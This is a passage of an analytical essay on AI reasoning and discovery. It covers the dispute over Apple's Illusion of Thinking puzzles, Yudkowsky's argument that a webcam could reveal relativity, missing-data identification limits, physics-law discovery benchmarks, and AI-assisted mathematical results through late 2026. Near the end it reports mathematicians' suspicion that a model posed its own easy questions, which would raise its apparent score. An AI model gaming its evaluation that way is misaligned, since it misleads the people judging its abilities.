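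Using what one knows is sometimes more intelligent than ignoring it. Feucht (2025), in *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ruth Byrne told people that Amy studies late in the library whenever she has an essay due, that she studies late there if it is open, and that she has an essay due now. It follows logically that Amy will study late, but 62% of the participants did not draw that conclusion, presumably because the library might be closed, which would be a good reason to hesitate in ordinary life.

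Feucht also describes interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held in Central Asia in 1931. Luria told a villager that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had only seen a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. He refused to accept a stranger's premise, which is different from being unable to reason.

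### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In the others, the models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with somebody else's agent.

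Reasoning models did no better than ordinary language models on the easiest puzzles, but they did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed almost every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be encountering fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

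Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. At ten tokens a move, a full solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, five times what Claude was allowed to write. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the models were still marked wrong for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

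Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke, and The Decoder notes that it contains many mistakes. But the objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Apple's researchers dropped the impossible cases, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The collapse remained after these changes, and with eight disks the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, dismissed the replies to Apple as weak. But he concedes in his article on the paper, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, that many people also fail with eight disks.

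*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a more careful critique, warns against ignoring mundane explanations in favour of the exciting hypothesis. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a fairly mundane one. They argue that a model doing a long, repetitive task pays a little attention to the wrong tokens, and that these small errors build up until one of them changes the output. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, the noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

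accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. The noise rate never changes, but a graph of the results would look like a collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they labelled the disks in random order and supplied the method. The formula fitted the results well except for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made the model follow one method, the formula fitted.

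A good fit doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, but it shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a model can't reason. The explanation works less well for the river puzzle, where the models failed within a few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. If so, the failure would reflect a real weakness in how the models handle unfamiliar problems.

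The two sides also disagree about tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that writes a program to a student who uses software in a calculus exam. The comparison is fair if we want to know what the model can do alone, but a test without tools is misleading for predicting what AI systems will achieve, because those systems will have tools.

Newer models can solve harder puzzles, but they still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable on the river puzzle, and GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems up to the sixth level of difficulty. But every model failed the hardest problems about measuring water with jugs. Small errors can cause sudden failure on a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, because each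 added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish 77% of eight-disk towers but fewer than 2% of twelve-disk ones. So sudden failure doesn't prove that models rely on brittle rules of thumb, although Utsho and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle. On several kinds, GPT-5 solved all five puzzles of normal difficulty and none of the five hard ones. On Solo, a form of Sudoku, it solved four of the five hard puzzles and none of the easy ones. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to where today's models fail.

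### Strange intelligence

A system that solves hard Sudokus and fails easy ones is hard to place on a scale from stupid to clever. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that no such scale exists, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly also thinks every mind involves trade-offs, as every machine does. Machines as a group are stronger and faster than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of AI.

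In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so for many goals in many environments. There is no uniquely correct way to weigh those goals against one another, so any single score for general intelligence is partly arbitrary. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make.

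They conclude that one ridiculous error doesn't show that an AI system is unintelligent. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this to mean that people lack general intelligence. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system can do the other things that people with high scores can do.

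Neither argument rules out superintelligence. If one system is better than another at everything, we can rank them without deciding how much each ability counts. Suppose people score 10 on each of a hundred abilities, and an AI scores anywhere from 12 to 5,000. The AI's abilities are extremely uneven, but it is still better than people at all of them. A superintelligence might not even need to be better at everything. People decide what happens to forests even though squirrels are better at finding acorns. Kelly's comparison with machines is also incomplete, because one AI system can use many specialised programs, much as a factory combines many machines.

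Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds are built differently from AI. That is plausible, but those advantages may not matter, and particular AI weaknesses can disappear quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's attempts to have Claude program a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one by itself in under ten minutes.

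Unfamiliar situations have been harder for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, puts them into simple games without telling them the rules or the goal. At least two people without special training have solved each game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory of the game and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right idea, such as that one game worked by reflection, but then went on considering Tetris, Pong and others instead of using it. Better deduction would not have fixed either failure, because both systems had trouble deciding which theory to trust.

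Opus 5 later did far better on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a similar test. Developers probably train most heavily for the best-known tests, so a model's score on one of them may be a poor predictor of how it will do on an unfamiliar game.

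## How much could a superintelligence infer from very little evidence?

The third of the four claims about superhuman minds is that they could get more out of the same evidence. The hard part is again deciding which theory to trust. The best-known statement of the claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and people as smart as Einstein are common. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as bits. After a month and a half the changes stop, leaving 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each.

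Physicists and cryptographers work on this one grid for ten years and end up with two main theories. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules. A second grid arrives and fits only the first theory. A third shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth, the physicists correctly predict almost everything they see. The senders turn out to be slow, rather stupid beings whose computer apparently runs our universe, and humanity outwits them. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have the same advantage over us that these humans have over the senders.

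Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newtonian mechanics higher. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass. The story isn't evidence for these claims, because he decided how much the grids in it would reveal. But he also argues on theoretical grounds that even Einstein came nowhere near the limit set by Solomonoff induction.

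### How Solomonoff induction works

Ray Solomonoff described this ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. It treats everything observed so far as a string of bits, and every program that prints bits as a hypothesis about where the string came from. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^−n, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add to at most 1. When a new bit arrives, the reasoner discards every program that printed a different one. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

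Suppose the true source of the data is a program of L bits, and the reasoner always bets on the side with more weight. Every wrong bet removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the true program's weight of 2^−L is never removed. After k mistakes, at most 2^−k is left, so k can't be larger than L. If a 1,000-bit program produced everything a webcam recorded, the reasoner would make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it watched. This is why Yudkowsky cares that the laws of physics are simple. But a program that reproduces webcam footage also has to describe the room, the apple and the camera, which takes far more bits than the laws do.

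Nobody can carry out this method, because some programs run forever without printing their next bit, and Turing proved that no program can identify all of them. A reasoner could run the shorter programs for a limited time, but it would never know how much weight it had missed. The weights also depend on the programming language. If a theory takes 300 more bits to write in one language than in another, its weight is 2^300 times smaller in the first. The choice of language hardly matters with plenty of relevant data, but with very little it can determine which theory gets the most weight.

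Yudkowsky accepts that no one can expect a single bit of data to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit is 1, and the rest predict 0. With probability p, the bit is 1 and removes 1 − p. With probability 1 − p, it is 0 and removes p. The average amount removed is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A very surprising bit might remove 99% of the probability, but the reasoner gives such a bit only a 1% chance.

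This limit is high, since twenty bits can pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses and a webcam frame has millions of bits. Yudkowsky mentions two other limits that matter more here. Redundant data contain no more information than their compressed version. A bit uncorrelated with some quantity contains no information about it, so a million bits about the colour of an apple may contain nothing about gravity.

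### What a webcam can see

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the apple claim, granting that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, the points near its centre move further across the image than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But further frames soon add very little, and the 2,001st contains almost nothing new.

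The third frame is the first that can show the apple accelerating. At 30 frames per second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about half a centimetre by the second and two centimetres by the third. A reasoner can calculate an acceleration from these positions, but it can't check that the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some parabola.

Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of gR/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. This comes to 9.8 × 6,400,000 / 300,000,000², or about 7 parts in 10 billion. Over a one-metre fall, the correction is about 0.7 nanometres. If the metre fills 1,000 pixels of a camera's image, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times the correction. Even a camera that could detect the difference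 couldn't show which theory was right, since a slightly different value of g would explain it just as well.

The frames don't even favour Newton's theory that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall towards the floor but don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their mutual attraction would move each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance, shielded from draughts.

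Someone who had seen only the apples could explain their fall in other ways. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the floor might attract everything with the same force per kilogram. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. titotal's critique opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and asks how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. But titotal admits that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that uses neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

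### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a single frame each of an apple and some grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, which was only that general relativity would be under consideration. titotal accepts that an AI might come up with the equations while playing with mathematics. In Solomonoff induction, every computable theory is under consideration before the first frame arrives, so the weaker claim hardly needs a webcam.

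The best reply in the comments was about whether Newton's theory or general relativity should rank first. Both predict almost exactly the same force between everyday objects, so measuring that force doesn't favour either. The ranking then depends on which theory is simpler, and Einstein's equation is short for anyone who knows the geometry of curved spaces well. titotal had argued that a programmer simulating an apple would never bother with relativity. The commenter answered that a law can be simple to state and hard to simulate, and that programmers round off positions without believing that space comes in steps. titotal replied that relativity looks natural only to someone who already knows the evidence Einstein had about light and electromagnetism, none of which is in the three frames. titotal is right that the frames contain no evidence for relativity over Newton, though the commenter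 was not defending the three-frame claim.

Thinking of a theory early is still valuable, because it helps a reasoner notice evidence that others have overlooked. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Einstein gave the first correct explanation in 1915, using general relativity. A mind that already had that theory in 1859 could have explained the discrepancy at once. This example shows how much people can miss in their data much better than the apple does.

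### Questions that more of the same data can't answer

Sometimes even unlimited data can't settle a question. Economists call this an identification problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses missing data as its main example.

Suppose 100 patients take a drug. Doctors follow up 80 of them, of whom 60 have recovered, and lose contact with the other 20. If none of those 20 recovered, the recovery rate is 60%, and if all of them did, it is 80%. In general, if a share r of the outcomes is known and their average is m, on a scale from 0 to 1, the true average lies between

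rm and rm + (1 − r).

Here r is 0.8 and m is 0.75, so the range is 0.6 to 0.8. Treating ten times as many patients would not change the range if the same share were lost. No amount of intelligence can narrow it without an assumption about the lost patients or a different kind of data, such as death records.

The usual assumption is that the lost patients are like the others, which gives a single answer of 75%. But patients may have stopped coming because they felt better or because they had died. A weaker assumption is that their recovery rate was within 25 percentage points of the others', so between 50% and 100%. That narrows the range for the overall recovery rate to between 70% and 80%. Dominitz and Manski give a more extreme example from a May 2024 poll, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without any assumption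 about the rest, his support could have been between 0.7% and 99.4%.

They also reject the idea that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which would undermine Solomonoff's weights. For example, the assumption that lost patients are like everyone else is very simple but often wrong. A defender of Solomonoff could reply that his method makes a limited number of mistakes if any program produced the data. That is a good reply for webcam footage, where the next frame shows whether the prediction was right, but it doesn't help with the lost patients because the reasoner never finds out what happened to them.

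Dominitz and Manski also predict that AI of the current kind won't choose assumptions better than people do, but their evidence for this is weaker. They mostly cite published machine-learning methods that fill gaps by assuming the missing data resemble the rest, and they didn't test how well a language model judges such assumptions. A superintelligence that knew more about why patients stay away might well choose better assumptions. It could also collect some of the missing data by phoning the patients.

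### A model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model can find a law of nature just by learning to predict. They trained a neural network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

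Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions for our own solar system were poor. For a larger set of systems, they had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five different samples gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

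Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, but didn't say that these values were forces. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of their predictions were still poor.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the original network had failed. One problem was that it divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens and had to learn from scratch which ones were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, their version still didn't calculate forces precisely. It represented the size and shape of the ellipse, which is how Johannes Kepler had described orbits before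 Newton. When it only had the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly.

In Newton's theory, the current position and the previous one are enough to predict the next, if they are close together in time. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew this, so the network had their help. The version that used ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods. This isn't surprising, because the training data contained only single planets on perfect ellipses, for which Kepler's description works as well as Newton's. The two give different predictions when planets pull on one another, for instance, but Vafa and colleagues left those pulls out of their simulations too. Training a network only to predict does little to favor a deeper law over a shallower one that predicts the data equally well.

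### Discovering laws by experiment

AI agents that can run experiments are a better test, because they can look for cases in which two theories predict different results. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, so that the models couldn't just recall a textbook. A model could place particles, watch them move and revise its theory. To pass, it had to both predict new movements and explain the law correctly.

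Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five. GPT-5.5 predicted movements more accurately but passed only 36% within five attempts, partly because it tended to settle on a theory early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both did better when they chose their own experiments than when a program placed the particles at random. They had the most trouble with worlds that contained something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

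Those agents at least knew they were looking for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues put 12 models in a simulated room and told them only to explore and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different, so that in one version, for example, heavier objects fell more slowly. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did both. Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

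In one of its successes, GPT-6 Astra used an experiment to settle what earlier observations could not. A red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was switching between red and blue. Watching the same two balls collide a thousand times wouldn't have shown which. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red, so the balls were swapping. Being able to build equipment also helped it a great deal. Without that option, it found the law in only 4.8% of runs. Raising the limit from 100 actions to 500 made no real difference, because it usually stopped after about 40.

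## How fast has AI made discoveries in mathematics?

Mathematics is the cleanest test of the fourth claim, that a smarter mind makes discoveries quickly, because a mathematician, unlike an agent in a simulated room, doesn't have to run an experiment to test a theory. A computer can hold the problem, search for a solution and check the answer. DeBardeleben points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) that each attempt can feed straight into the next, because no physical experiment interrupts the search.

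A good example is the degree-diameter problem, which asks for the largest network in which no node has more than a certain number of links and no two nodes are more than a certain number of steps apart. With three links and two steps, the network can have at most 10 nodes: any starting node, its three neighbours, and two more neighbours for each of those. Such a network exists. With three steps, the same count allows 22 nodes, but the largest possible network has only 20. In most larger cases nobody knows the best answer, though a program can quickly check any proposed network.

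A public table lists the records for 126 such cases. Its log contains 192 new records from 2026 up to October 7, across 80 of the cases. DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible. Still, we would expect this pattern once searching and checking both take little effort.

### From false alarms to the unit distance problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and AI developers now use the open ones as an informal test. The first solutions credited to AI turned out not to be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who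 keeps the main database of Erdős problems, didn't know about. At Christmas two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI proof of another problem, but a few hours later somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By January 4 they had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts.

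Two tests from the first half of 2026 used fixed lists of problems, so their success rates can be calculated. For First Proof, eleven mathematicians chose ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten. At least five were probably right, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, though OpenAI had first counted six. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each problem attempted, each success cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $12,000 at $300 an attempt.

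On May 20 OpenAI announced the first AI solution to a famous open problem. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found an arrangement that gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with 10^100 points, n^0.014 is only about 25.

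OpenAI (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

On August 1 OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of a model called Astra. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. Groups describe symmetries, and since 1999 mathematicians had wondered whether shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate every group. Astra constructed a group that they can't approximate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find all ten results at roughly $2,000, an average of about $200 each. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, instead read the $2,000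 as the cost of each solution.

That covers only finding the solutions. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote Lean versions of all ten. Willison also noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had originally said nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

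### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a flow that does, in which a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

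According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched its first agents on September 1, and they reached a proof on September 5, about 88 hours later. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, which sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would be about 100 years.

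OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At that rate, Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million, more than 30,000 times the average cost of the August results. OpenAI used a newer model whose real cost could be quite different, but the 88 hours clearly depended on how many agents the company could afford to run at once.

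People steered the agents a good deal. They told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising Millennium problem, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new result. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through.

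The researchers had started because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was actually about work on fluids without viscosity by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, though it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. The rumour alone may have saved time, because hearing that a problem has been solved gives people a good reason to pay for an expensive attempt.

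### The October release and its errors

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, after giving it about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

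The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists about a hundred of these, mostly in computer science and combinatorics. One family concerns colouring the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that four colours are too few and seven are enough. The new result is that five are also too few. If the three-hour average applies to each family, one agent would have needed about 1,100 hours, or a month and a half, to produce all 372. With enough agents working in parallel, OpenAI could have produced them in an afternoon.

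OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error (such as a plus that should have been a minus) that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on a construction with the same fault. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). It says it found these problems in an internal audit (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), so it finished checking the manuscripts only after publishing them.

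Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because it counts only problems that people noticed almost at once. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 have no computer check. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, Understanding AI reported that the release contained 706 results. Three withdrawals would leave 719 manuscripts, so either OpenAI removed more or the two figures count different things.

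Experts can't review the manuscripts nearly as fast as the model wrote them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A badly written proof may still be correct, but it takes people longer to check.

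The share of the 4,000 problems that the model solved is uncertain. The 372 families equal about 9% of that number, but a family may contain a main result, some consequences and an alternative proof, and some families make only partial progress. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The true rate would be higher if the model also solved many minor problems that were left out, and lower if the unchecked proofs contain errors.

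We know little about the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or ran contrary to what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. A model that does this may pick questions it can answer, which would raise its score without making it better at other people's questions. OpenAI also departed from its fixed procedure for some prominent results, including one about the Riemann zeta function. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This would be more useful than any single percentage, because mathematicians could see which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

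### The Riemann hypothesis in six weeks

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. If they do, a standard formula for the number of primes below a given number is always very accurate. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by less than 2 × 10^10, or about one part in 100 million.

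In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a bound on how many of the zeros must lie on the line, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 10. At the time, Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On November 20, just over three months later, Alpöge published a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude.

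Levent Alpöge and Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks. By Alpöge's account, reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), it began in earnest on October 6. The breakthrough came on November 15, and a day later the proof also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on October 6. OpenAI's result therefore seems to have helped a competitor within weeks.

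Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Dozens of people recompiled the files without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The communities also checked that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, not an easier statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, one of them in a little over three minutes.

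Alpöge chose the direction of the search, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the proof without him. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a situation where a similar combination might work for the Riemann hypothesis. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He could hardly have written 17 million lines of Lean in six weeks without Claude, and he admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

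On the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of a completely different proof. The draft is more than 900 pages long, and he worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it isn't fit for submission, and mathematicians are still working through it.

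The ratio of twelve years to six weeks, about a hundred to one, is a poor measure of how much faster AI is, because Masullo worked largely alone, while Alpöge had an AI company's computing power and could build on results published only that autumn. If Masullo's draft is correct, people were also closer to a proof than almost anyone realised.

### Missed forecasts

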